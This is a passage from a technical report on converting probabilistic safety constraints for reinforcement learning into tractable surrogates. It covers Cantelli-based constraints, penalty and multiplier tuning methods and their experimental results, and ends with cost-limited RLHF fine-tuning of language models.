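The condition on the mean is necessary because the square on the right is also large when μ is far above d. With d = 5, a policy whose cost is always 10 has zero variance, so it satisfies the inequality even though it exceeds the limit in every episode. If μ equals d, the inequality requires zero variance, so every episode's cost is exactly d, which is within the limit.

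The constraint also has a simpler form, μ + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d. The limit must lie a certain number of standard deviations above the mean, and this number grows quickly as δ falls:

| δ | Required by Cantelli's inequality | Sufficient for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 3.1 |

If d = 100 and the mean cost is 50, the standard deviation may be at most 7.1 for δ = 0.02 and 1.6 for δ = 0.001.

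Of the four warehouse policies, with d = 5 and δ = 0.05, only policy A passes:

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Cantelli's bound on P(C > 5) | True P(C > 5) | Meets CVaR ≤ 5 | Meets the Cantelli constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 96 | 0.914 | 0.04 | no | no |
| C | 0.6 | 3.24 | 0.143 | 0.10 | no | no |
| D | 2.25 | 0.5625 | 0.069 | 0 | yes | no |

Policy D's cost never exceeds 4.5, yet D fails the test because another policy with the same mean and variance breaks the chance constraint. That policy's cost is 5.01 in 6.9% of episodes and about 2.05 in the rest. No test based on the mean and variance alone can distinguish the two policies. In this sense, as Tangri and Calliess note, Cantelli's inequality is the tightest bound available from two moments.

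If costs are never negative, however, Markov's inequality sometimes gives a tighter bound. For policy B it gives 2/5 = 0.4, compared with 0.914 from Cantelli's inequality. Markov's bound is tighter whenever the variance is larger than μ(d − μ), which is 6 for B.

### Stricter than CVaR

Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies CVaR ≤ d, and therefore the chance constraint. To show this, give each episode a weight W of 1/δ if it belongs to the worst fraction δ and 0 otherwise. The average weight is 1, and CVaR is the expected value of WC. It follows that

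CVaR_δ(C) − μ = E[(W − 1)(C − μ)] ≤ σ√(1/δ − 1).

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the covariance of two quantities is at most the product of their standard deviations. The variance of W is 1/δ − 1, or less if several episodes tie at the edge of the tail and share the weight. CVaR is therefore at most μ + σ√(1/δ − 1), and the Cantelli constraint keeps this sum within d.

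The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states a stronger result, which it credits to Zymler and colleagues (2013). Among all distributions with a given mean and variance, the highest possible VaR equals the highest possible CVaR. A designer who relies on these two moments therefore gets the CVaR guarantee without a stricter test, because any test that guarantees the chance constraint from the mean and variance alone must already be about as strict.

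The two worst cases are equal only in some settings. According to *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026), the equality comes from the link between Cantelli's inequality and the second moment, and no equally general formula exists for limits on higher moments such as skewness. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) finds that the two can differ when the loss includes an extra penalty on the part above a threshold.

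### Turning the squared total into a cost per step

The variance is E[C²] − μ². The mean is already a sum of per-step costs, but the square of the total is not. Let k_t again be the cost accumulated before step t. During that step the squared running total grows by

(k_t + c_t)² − k_t² = c_t² + 2k_t c_t.

Adding up these increases over the episode gives C². For step costs of 2 and 3, the charges are 4 and 9 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 21, which sum to 25, or 5². As with the tail charge, the state has to include the running cost because the charge depends on it. With discounted costs, the state must also include the current discount weight.

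The term μ² can't become a per-step cost even with this larger state, because it multiplies the averages of two independent episodes. Tangri and Calliess deal with it by using the mean of the current policy. The constraint has the form

(1/δ − 1)E[C²] + 2dμ − μ²/δ − d² ≤ 0,

and near a policy with mean μ, its gradient is the same as that of the per-step cost

(1/δ − 1)(c_t² + 2k_t c_t) + 2(d − μ/δ)c_t.

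The second term is negative when μ is above δd, so the constraint can reject a policy that never costs more than one it accepts. Suppose policy A always costs 4, and policy B costs 4 in half of its episodes and nothing in the others. Both have the same CVaR, and A passes because its variance is 0. But B has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so its Cantelli bound is 4/13, or about 0.31, and B fails.

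For this second policy, the per-step charges add up to 19C² − 70C over an episode. The total is 0 for an episode with a cost of 0 and −64 for an episode with a cost of 2. A learner can therefore reduce the penalty by raising the cost of its lowest-cost episodes. In the warehouse, the robot would have an incentive to spend two seconds too close to people in episodes where it could have kept its distance. CVaR doesn't have this problem because costs below the threshold add nothing to the charge.

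Tangri and Calliess added the constraint to constrained policy optimization (CPO) and named the result Canary. At each update, Canary estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the reward, the mean cost and the mean squared cost. It then picks the change that most improves the estimated reward while satisfying both constraints, within a limit on how far the action probabilities may move. If no permitted change can bring the mean cost down to d, Canary ignores the reward and reduces the mean cost as far as it can. If the mean cost constraint can be met but the Cantelli constraint cannot, it again ignores the reward and reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint.

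### Earlier use in process control

Chemical engineers had already combined Cantelli's inequality with reinforcement learning. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis et al., 2021) simulated a reactor in which microalgae produce lutein, a pigment. The controller set the light and the inflow of nitrate six times per batch. Three constraints on the reactor's contents had to hold throughout with 99.9% probability.

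They used Boole's inequality to divide the permitted risk of 0.001 equally among the three constraints. They then used Cantelli's inequality to calculate a safety margin, called a back-off, between each limit and the expected state of the reactor. The mean and variance needed for this inequality came from a statistical model trained on 32 simulated batches. The agent lost reward at each step where the state came closer to a limit than the back-off allowed.

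With a risk of 0.00033 per constraint, the inequality requires a back-off of about 55 standard deviations. Mowbray and colleagues describe such margins as overly conservative and multiply each one by a factor between 0 and 1. They chose the factors with a search that trained a policy for each candidate and tested it in simulation. The inequality doesn't guarantee safety with these smaller back-offs, so the assurance comes from the tests. Even the full back-offs would not have guaranteed 99.9%, because they divided the risk among the constraints but not among the six steps. Applying Boole's inequality over all steps and constraints limits the probability of any violation to about 0.6%.

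The final policy met every constraint in all 500 simulated runs, with an average objective of 15.23. Control plans that ignored the uncertainty scored about 16.6 to 16.7 but met the constraints in only 5% to 7% of runs. The safety margin therefore lowered the objective by about 8%. By the 3/N rule, 500 runs without a violation show that the risk is below about 0.6%, which is six times the permitted 0.1%.

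### Tests on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with four other methods, using δ = 0.02 and undiscounted costs:

- PPO had no constraint.
- CPO limited the probability of a violation directly, through an indicator cost.
- CPPO, a version of PPO, limited CVaR with an adjustable multiplier.
- CVaR-CPO limited CVaR with the quantile critic described earlier.

EcoAnt and PointGoal are the battery and hazard tasks described earlier, with cost limits of 150 and 100. In IcyLake, an agent crossed a four-by-four grid of tiles. Each visit to an icy tile added 1 to the cost, and the limit was 5.5. Each method trained with 30 random seeds per task. The results are averages over the second half of training, and a seed counts as safe if at most 2% of its episodes in that period exceeded the limit.

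| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Safe seeds | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
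| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it gave up a lot of reward. On EcoAnt, its return was 6% of PPO's. PPO drained too much of the battery in most episodes, so its return is not a reasonable target for a safe agent. CPO is a more useful comparison because it exceeded the limit in 3% of episodes, just above the permitted 2%. Its return was two and a half times Canary's. Training CPO with a stricter limit might have brought it within 2%, but the experiment did not include such a run.

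On PointGoal, Canary and CVaR-CPO tied at 26 safe seeds out of 30. CVaR-CPO's return was 2.4 higher, but that difference is close to its statistical uncertainty. On IcyLake, Canary was clearly safer, with 26 safe seeds to CVaR-CPO's 16, but its return was about a quarter lower.

CPPO's poor results do not seem to come from a lack of tuning. It was the only method Tangri and Calliess tuned. On IcyLake, all 12 combinations of settings they tried led to violation rates between 32% and 37%, about the same as without a constraint. On EcoAnt, even the best setting led to about twice the permitted rate.

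Tangri and Calliess attribute Canary's reliability to its strict constraint and its less noisy estimates. As evidence for the second cause, they measured how much the violation rate fluctuated late in training, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. On EcoAnt, the standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points for Canary and 1.68 for CVaR-CPO. But Canary's violation rate stayed near 0.2%, which left it little room to fluctuate, so its strict constraint could explain part of the difference. On IcyLake, where the two methods had similar violation rates, the standard deviations were almost equal (0.71 and 0.75).

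### Safe in practice without meeting the surrogate

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed violated the Cantelli constraint on average over the second half of training, so satisfying the constraint does not explain the low violation rates. The median distances given earlier, 6.1 standard deviations for EcoAnt and 5.0 for PointGoal, fall short of the seven that δ = 0.02 requires. At these distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The actual rates were much lower because the real cost distributions were less extreme than the worst case. The Gaussian estimate discussed earlier has the opposite error. It assumes too much about the distribution and greatly underestimates these tails.

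On these two tasks, the evidence of safety is therefore the measured violation rate, since the inequality does not certify that the policy meets the 2% limit. Fully satisfying the surrogate might have reduced the reward further. The recovery steps may also explain some of the lost reward, because they ignore reward and Canary uses them whenever it cannot meet the constraint.

On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 seeds ended up inside the limit set by the surrogate. They were more cautious than the Cantelli constraint required, so optimisation added a safety margin on top of the one from the inequality. In a separate test on this task, with a cost limit of 15 and 500 seeds, Tangri and Calliess varied δ and found that violation rates settled at between a quarter and a half of δ. An engineer could compensate by training with a larger δ and checking the final policy against the real limit. The right adjustment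 depends on the task, since the violation rate on EcoAnt was about a tenth of δ.

### When the estimates are less noisy

The mean and variance use information from every episode that has any cost. Let f be the fraction of such episodes. For a fixed policy, Tangri and Calliess prove that the relative variance of the Cantelli constraint and its gradient is of order 1/(fN), without a factor that grows as δ falls. If every episode has some cost, all 1,000 episodes in a batch contribute, compared with about one for CVaR at δ = 0.001. In measurements on IcyLake, the relative variance rose as δ fell for the indicator and CVaR constraints but stayed flat for Cantelli's. This fits the prediction, even though the gradient estimates there relied on critics, which the theorem does not cover.

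The advantage depends mainly on f being much larger than δ. This is true for energy use, since every episode uses some energy, but not for collisions if the agent rarely collides. When f is at most δ, VaR is 0, and CVaR uses the same episodes as the mean and variance. A designer could add a cost for coming close to obstacles, so that most episodes have a nonzero cost, but the constraint would then limit the total of these costs instead of the probability of a collision.

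In the extreme case, an episode costs 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. With the limit d just below 1, the Cantelli constraint is then practically the same as requiring a failure probability of at most δ, so it is neither stricter nor less noisy than the indicator. Lowering d only makes it stricter. With d = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it allows failures in just 1.3% of episodes, whereas the original probabilistic constraint allows 5% for any d from 0 up to 1.

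A high f is not sufficient either, because the theorem also assumes that costs do not vary too widely among episodes with nonzero cost. Suppose every episode costs 1, except for one in 500 that costs 100. With d = 5 and δ = 0.001, this policy violates the chance constraint. But 82% of batches of 100 episodes contain no episode that costs 100. In those batches the estimated variance is 0, and the policy appears to satisfy the Cantelli constraint comfortably. The mean and variance can reveal a tail that grows gradually out of ordinary costs, but not a rare, very high cost that has not yet occurred in the data.

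The proof also assumes that the terms for the mean and the mean square don't nearly cancel each other, and the comparison excludes policies very close to the boundary of a constraint, where the signal vanishes. The theorem covers estimates that use the true mean cost, which a learner doesn't know. Canary uses the batch average instead, which makes policies look slightly safer than they are, but this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With one further assumption, Tangri and Calliess show that the noise in the practical gradient estimate still grows no faster than 1/(fN).

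Low noise also helps little if no good policy can satisfy the constraint. A fixed policy whose costs vary at all fails the Cantelli constraint once δ is small enough, because the required gap between its mean cost and the limit keeps growing as δ shrinks. At small δ, the indicator constraint becomes hard to estimate, while the Cantelli constraint stays easy to estimate but rejects more and more policies that meet the original requirement.

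### What the training-time bound leaves out

CPO has a theoretical limit on how far a single update can break an expected-cost constraint, and Tangri and Calliess extend it to the Cantelli constraint. The argument is that an update relies on data from the old policy, and the resulting error is small if the new policy stays close to the old one. For the mean cost, the bound is

μ_new ≤ d + α√(2κ) γ/(1 − γ)²,

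where κ is the permitted average change in the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between old and new action probabilities. The number α is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. The bound on the Cantelli constraint has the same factor and also grows with 1/δ.

With κ = 0.01, as in the experiments, and γ = 0.99, the factor that multiplies α is about 1,400. It rises to about 141,000 at γ = 0.999 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The experiments used undiscounted costs (γ = 1), so the bound did not apply to them. A smaller γ makes the bound finite but weakens the constraint on late costs.

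The bound also assumes exact values for the mean, the mean square and the effect of each action. Canary estimates all of them from a batch of episodes and learned critics, and Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that the bound omits the estimation errors. The bound on the Cantelli constraint applies only to ordinary updates, not to recovery steps.

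## Setting the size of the penalty

Training usually enforces a converted constraint by subtracting λ times its cost from the reward. The agent then takes any risk that brings enough reward to offset this penalty, whereas a limit would cap its risk at δ however much reward extra risk would bring.

### A price cannot select a mixture

Suppose a robot has two policies. The safe policy has a return of 1 and never fails. The risky policy has a return of 2 and fails in 20% of episodes. With δ = 0.05, the robot does best by choosing the risky policy with probability 0.25 at the start of each episode. It then fails in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of episodes and has an expected return of 1.25.

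With a penalty of λ per failed episode, the safe policy is worth 1 and the risky one 2 − 0.2λ. The two are equal at λ = 5:

| λ | Safe policy | 75/25 mixture | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

With a penalty below 5, the learner picks the risky policy, and above 5 it picks the safe one. At exactly 5, the mixture ties with both policies and with every other mixture, including those that break the limit, so maximising the penalised return does not single it out. Even so, 5 is the correct Lagrange multiplier, because adding λδ = 0.25 to the best penalised value of 1 gives the best constrained return, 1.25.

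A fixed penalty can work if the robot has better intermediate options. A third policy with a return of 1.3 and a risk of 0.05 would have the highest penalised return for any λ between about 4.7 and 6. With a return of 1.2, it would never have the highest, because randomising between the other two policies gives a higher return at the same risk. If the learner cannot randomise, this third policy would be the best one permitted, but no fixed λ would lead to it.

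### Why guarantees concern averages

Many algorithms adjust λ during training by multiplier ascent. If p_k is the violation probability of the policy at update k and h is a step size, the rule is

λ_(k+1) = max(0, λ_k + h(p_k − δ)).

With h = 1 and λ starting at 4.98, the learner picks the risky policy, so λ rises by 0.15 to 5.13. The learner then picks the safe policy three times while λ falls to 5.08, 5.03 and 4.98, and the cycle repeats. One policy in four is risky, so the average risk over training is 0.05 and the average return is 1.25, although neither policy has these values itself.

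The update rule explains why a guarantee on the average is easy to prove. Each update raises λ by at least h(p_k − δ), because the floor at zero can only push λ up. Adding up K updates and rearranging gives

average of p_k ≤ δ + (λ_K − λ_0)/(hK).

If λ stays bounded, the last term vanishes as training continues. As with the guarantee by Chen and colleagues, the final policy can still break the limit. In this example, it is either too cautious or four times too risky. An engineer could reproduce the average by saving all the policies and drawing one at random for each episode, but not by saving only the last one.

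### How large a fixed penalty has to be

A large enough fixed penalty can guarantee the chance constraint, at some cost in reward. Let M be the penalty for each violating episode. Let R be the most that any policy's return can exceed the return of a chosen policy that never violates the constraint. If π* is optimal for the penalised problem, it does at least as well there as the violation-free policy, which pays no penalty:

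J(π*) − M · P(violation under π*) ≥ J(violation-free policy).

Rearranging gives

P(violation under π*) ≤ R/M.

A penalty of M = R/δ is therefore enough. In the two-policy example R is 1, so the formula gives M = 20, although any M above 5 produces the safe policy. The bound is exact at M = 5, where the risky policy is also optimal and fails with probability R/M = 1/5.

If every policy carries some risk, the same argument works with a reference policy that violates the constraint with probability p₀. The bound becomes p₀ + R/M, so this argument cannot guarantee a δ below p₀, however large the penalty is.

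R is rarely known, but a crude bound may be available. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, no return exceeds 100. A penalty of 2,000 is then enough for δ = 0.05, and 100,000 for δ = 0.001.

### Penalties on the total cost

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, prove such bounds for limits on an episode's total cost. Their state includes the cost accumulated so far, and the penalties begin at the step where the total passes d. They divide each penalty by γ^t to cancel the discounting. The table shows three of their schedules for d = 5 and four steps that each cost 2, so that the third step passes the limit:

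| Schedule | Third step | Fourth step | Episode total | Guarantee for an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost | 6λ | 2λ | λC = 8λ | P(C > d) ≤ R/(λd) |
| Flat | 3λ | λ | λ(T+1) = 4λ | P(C > d) ≤ R/(λ(T+1)) |
| Excess | λ | 2λ | λ(C − d) = 3λ | E[(C − d)+] ≤ R/λ |

The whole-cost guarantee follows because every violating episode incurs a penalty of more than λd. With R = 1, d = 5 and δ = 0.05, λ = 4 is enough.

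For the flat schedule, Jiang and colleagues also prove that the penalised problem is equivalent to a chance-constrained one. If π* is optimal under the penalty, then no policy with the same or lower risk has a higher return, since such a policy would also have a higher penalised value. But the risk limit in the constrained problem is the risk of π* itself, which depends on λ. In the two-policy example, this risk is 0.20 for total penalties below 5 and 0 for those above 5. The designer can always bring the risk below a chosen δ by making the penalty large enough, but there may be no penalty that produces the best policy for that δ.

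Jiang and colleagues describe the excess schedule as a CVaR constraint. In this report's terms, it is the tail charge with the threshold η fixed at d, and it limits the average overshoot. It does not bound the violation probability. If d = 5, a policy that costs 5.01 in every episode always violates the limit, but its average overshoot is only 0.01. The schedule also does not guarantee CVaR ≤ d, because the threshold formula gives only CVaR ≤ d + R/(λδ).

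Moving the threshold below d closes this gap. Suppose the penalty is λ(C − η)+, and let R_η be the reward gap to a policy that never costs more than η. The same argument limits the expected excess over η to R_η/λ, so CVaR is at most η + R_η/(λδ). That is no more than d if

λ ≥ R_η / (δ(d − η)).

With δ = 0.05, d = 5, η = 4 and R_η = 1, a λ of 20 is enough.

### When the policy is not optimal

All these bounds rely on π* having a penalised value at least as high as that of a violation-free policy. A trained policy may do worse. If its penalised value is ε below the optimum, the bound weakens to (R + ε)/M, and a larger M doesn't necessarily help because ε can grow with it. Suppose training gets stuck on the risky policy with M = 20. Its penalised value is 2 − 4 = −2, while the optimum is 1, so ε = 3. The bound is then (1 + 3)/20 = 0.20, which is correct but too weak to rule out the risky policy.

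Large penalties also make training noisier. With M = 2,000 and a violation probability of 0.05, the penalty alone has a standard deviation of about 436 per episode, while returns in that example never exceed 100. The agent may then learn to avoid violations by giving up on the task. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, an agent had to cross a field with a puddle in the middle. One of their two algorithms always met the cost limit but never reached the goal, while the other met the limit and had the best results of the methods tested.

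The algorithms of Jiang and colleagues start with a large λ and multiply it by 0.95 whenever no recent episode has exceeded the limit, down to a set minimum. Because this rule never raises λ, the starting value and the minimum both matter, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that both may need tuning for each task. The rule also requires a batch with no violations, rather than a violation rate of δ, before it lowers λ. Their experiments covered limits on expected cost and CVaR but not chance constraints, so only the proof supports the chance-constraint bound. They said they left out chance constraints because there was no existing method to compare with, although Chow and colleagues had published one in 2015.

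*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a 2024 version of the work by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, adds an example with three routes and an expected-cost limit of 4. Two routes have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. Each route must have a probability of at least 0.1. If only the routes that exceed the limit incur a penalty, λ = 1.1 is enough for a safe policy, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian penalty on all costs needs λ = 2.6.

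Both methods end with the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and has an expected reward of 4. Its expected cost is 3.4 by the figures given (the paper gives 3.8), so it leaves part of the allowance unused. Taking the third route half the time would use the full allowance and raise the expected reward to 5.5. Neither method finds this policy, because each penalty makes the learner jump from the lowest permitted probability for the third route to the highest.

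### Sauté RL and limits that must always hold

If the limit must hold in every episode, the size of the penalty needs less careful tuning. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining cost budget, which starts at d, to the state. Once the budget falls below zero, the agent receives −n at every step instead of its usual reward. With an infinite n, any policy with a finite expected return must stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values for finite n converge to those for infinite n as n grows. They also prove that for finite n the Bellman recursion holds and the optimal policy needs only the state and the remaining budget.

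A standard learner can therefore train on the modified environment without changes to its algorithm. But with finite n, the guarantee again has the form R/M, and M depends on when the violation occurs. If rewards are never negative and the task has no fixed end, an agent whose budget is spent at step t loses at least nγ^t/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this is 100n at the start but only about 13n at step 200. As with the single penalty for crossing the limit, the agent has no reason to limit further damage once the budget is gone. The cost-dependent schedules by Jiang and colleagues continue to penalize further damage.

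The budget in Sauté RL is an amount of cost within one episode, while δ is a share of episodes. During an episode, the agent cannot observe how much of a 5% allowance other episodes have used. In the two-policy example, a large enough n leads to the safe policy and a return of 1, although the chance constraint would permit 1.25. Raising the cost budget does not correct this, because a budget of 8 instead of 5 would allow the agent to exceed 5 in every episode. If every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget, no policy has a finite return when n is infinite.

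Sootla and colleagues did five training runs per task and tested each final policy for 100 episodes. On a pendulum task, none of these episodes exceeded the budget, while some did with methods that limit average cost. Sootla and colleagues describe the policies as safe with probability one, but 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation risk of up to about 3% per episode. On harder navigation tasks, a few episodes exceeded the budget.

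In a task with a double pendulum, the methods that limit average cost behaved much like the mixture above. They prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and met the limit only on average. Changing n had a moderate effect. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because the task's own costs were between 0 and 1. They note that the method does not prevent violations during training.

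### Feedback control of the multiplier

Adjusting λ avoids having to know R, but multiplier ascent responds late. The penalty grows only after violations have accumulated, and it stays high for a while after they stop. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a control engineering problem, with the penalty weight as the input and the safety probability as the output.

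In this view, multiplier ascent is an integral controller, which responds to the sum of past errors. A quadratic penalty on the violation is a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error. Its weight is K_P(p − δ) when p is above δ, and zero otherwise. Proportional control alone leaves a permanent violation, as does the regularised multiplier of Montenegro and colleagues. Raising K_P reduces the violation, but small changes in p then cause large changes in the weight.

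Peng and colleagues combine the two:

I ← max(0, I + (p − δ)),
λ = max(0, K_P(p − δ) + K_I · I).

The proportional term reacts at once, and the integral term supplies the weight that remains necessary when p = δ.

In the two-policy example, suppose the robot chooses the risky policy with probability w, and training changes w in small steps along the exact gradient. Under multiplier ascent alone, w and λ circle around w = 0.25 and λ = 5. Adding the proportional term damps the circling, because it lowers the penalty as soon as the risk falls and raises it as soon as the risk rises. w can then settle at 0.25, which gives the desired mixture. This requires a policy that can randomise and an accurate estimate of its risk.

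Under a strict limit, the integral rises much faster than it falls. With δ = 0.001, one update at a violation probability of 0.5 adds 0.499 to I, while a perfectly safe policy removes only 0.001 per update. Undoing the one unsafe update therefore takes 499 safe ones, during which the agent is too cautious. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues stop the integral while the violation p − δ is above 0.2 and slow it to 30% of its normal speed between 0.05 and 0.2. The proportional term handles these large violations.

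They tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another closely while keeping a minimum gap. The gap had to hold throughout 40 steps with a probability of 90% or 99.9%. They trained on this probability directly, using a known model of the cars and a smooth approximation of the indicator to calculate its gradient. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Method | Safety requirement | Oscillation |
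|---|---|---|
| Proportional only, K_P = 12 | missed | not the main problem |
| Proportional only, K_P = 80 | closer | rapid, especially at 90% |
| Integral only, K_I = 18 | met in the long run | periodic at 90% |
| Combined, K_P = 15 and K_I = 0.6 | met at both levels | no periodic oscillation |

The combined method also had the highest reward among the methods that met the requirement. In a separate test with a 99.9% requirement, Peng and colleagues chose five starting policies that were safe less than half the time. Without the pause in the integral, the agent quickly became completely safe but then collected little reward for a long time. With the pause, it met the requirement and earned more reward.

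The evidence comes from a single driving task whose 40 steps cover only four seconds. The method also depends on simulation that takes little compute, since each update used 4,096 simulated runs. Even with that many runs, the typical error in estimating a risk of 0.001 is about half the risk.

### Scaling the correction by the slope of the constraint

The right proportional gain also depends on how strongly the policy's parameters affect the cost. A correction that barely changes the cost in one part of training may overshoot in another. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, adapt the gain to this slope. (The name stands for constraint-sensitive policy optimization.) Their constraint is on expected cost. Let g be the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit, and ∇g its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To first order, the smallest parameter change that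 removes the violation has length g/|∇g|. CSPO aims for a fraction α of this change by using the weight

λ + α · max(g, 0)/|∇g|²

in place of λ. If the cost is 10 above its limit, the added weight is 2.5α when the gradient has length 2, but only 0.1α when it has length 10. The extra term disappears once the policy meets the limit, so the constrained problem keeps the same first-order solutions. The ordinary multiplier still has to supply the long-run penalty.

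The theory does not prove that the final policy is safe. Belouadah and colleagues show that a small enough update reduces the violation when the violation is above a threshold proportional to 1/α. Below that threshold, the reward may affect the update more than the penalty does. For a fixed λ, they also bound the smallest gradient reached during a round of updates, but the gradient at the end of the round may be larger.

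CSPO was compared with eleven other algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. Its average cost over the last 100 epochs, each 20,000 training steps long, was within the limit on every task. Among the methods that met the limit, it had the best return on all four navigation tasks. But on the HalfCheetah running task its return was 2,008, while another method that met the limit reached 2,871.

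The table gives the average number of epochs needed to return within the limit after exceeding it, with the number of violations in brackets:

| Task | CSPO | Multiplier ascent | Ascent with quadratic penalty | Proportional-integral-derivative multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 (66) | 7.1 (112) | 4.1 (116) | 6.5 (144) |
| PointButton | 3.7 (104) | 5.1 (83) | 5.2 (145) | 5.0 (125) |
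| Ant | 5.2 (123) | 14.0 (122) | 4.6 (139) | 8.9 (135) |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 (40) | 26.3 (110) | 3.2 (84) | 9.3 (118) |

CSPO's clearest benefit is faster recovery, and its reduction in violations is less consistent. It recovered faster than plain multiplier ascent on all nine tasks, though the quadratic penalty method, which doesn't adjust for the slope, was faster still on three of them. CSPO had the fewest violations of the six algorithms compared on five tasks. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A version that set α automatically from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve the reward.

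A designer could apply CSPO to a chance constraint by using the single charge for crossing the limit as the cost. But Belouadah and colleagues warn that gradient estimates may become noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous, and this charge is both. Noise also biases the correction by inflating the estimated squared length of the gradient. In the earlier example of an agent that takes two risky or cautious actions, the plain yes-or-no estimate from one episode has a variance about 50 times the squared gradient. Averaging 100 episodes would still overstate the squared length by about 50%, so the correction would typically be too weak.

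## Limiting harmful outputs when fine-tuning language models

Developers of language models have the same conversion problem when they want a model to be helpful but rarely harmful. They usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses with high scores. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost model, which learns from separate comparisons to score how harmful a response is. The method limits the average of this score, so it can still allow rare but severely harmful responses.

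### A response as an episode

The prompt x is the starting state, and each token (a word or part of a word) is an action. The state at each step consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far. Choosing a token simply adds it to the text, so the only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's own choices. The finished response y is the episode, and the cost model gives it a total cost C = c(x, y). Safe RLHF then solves

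maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · (drift from the reference model) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d.

The expectations are averages over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. The reference model is the language model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from it.

This mapping ignores the rest of the conversation. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats the exchange as a process without a fixed end, because people may keep interacting with the model. The choice affects whether a probability limit applies to a single response or to the whole conversation. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, about 18% of 20-response conversations contain a harmful one.

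### What a limit on average cost permits

The strictest requirement would be c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and response y. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) notes that this is hard to achieve with neural networks. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a single possible harmful response would violate the requirement. Safe RLHF and several later methods therefore limit the expected cost instead.

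In Safe RLHF, a score above 0 means that a response is harmful, and a score of 0 or less means that it is safe. Very safe responses can therefore offset harmful ones. Both of these models have an expected cost of exactly 0:

| Model | Safe responses | Harmful responses | Share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare severe harm | cost −1 | cost 19 | 5% |
| Frequent mild harm | cost −9 | cost 1 | 90% |

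The first model shows a familiar problem, in which the average hides a rare catastrophe. The second could not occur with the non-negative costs of the earlier sections, because limiting the average to 0 would then rule out practically all harm. Markov's inequality requires non-negative costs, so it gives no bound here unless the scores have a known minimum. If the minimum is −9, the inequality can be applied after adding 9 to every score, but it still allows 90% of responses to have a cost of 1 or more, as in the second model.

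### Where the per-token signal comes from

The cost model scores only finished text, so implementations usually charge the whole cost at the last token. The reward arrives there too. The penalty for drifting from the reference model, by contrast, splits into one term per token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so

β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ_t β log( π(y_t | text so far) / π_ref(y_t | text so far) ).

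With β = 0.1, a token that has probability 0.8 under the model and 0.2 under the reference model gets a penalty of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. This penalty applies to harmless and harmful changes alike. Harm is still measured by one number per response, so the learner has the same difficulty assigning credit as with the yes-or-no outcome discussed earlier.

The drift penalty also changes how λ works. For a fixed λ, Du and colleagues give the optimal policy as

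π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β ).

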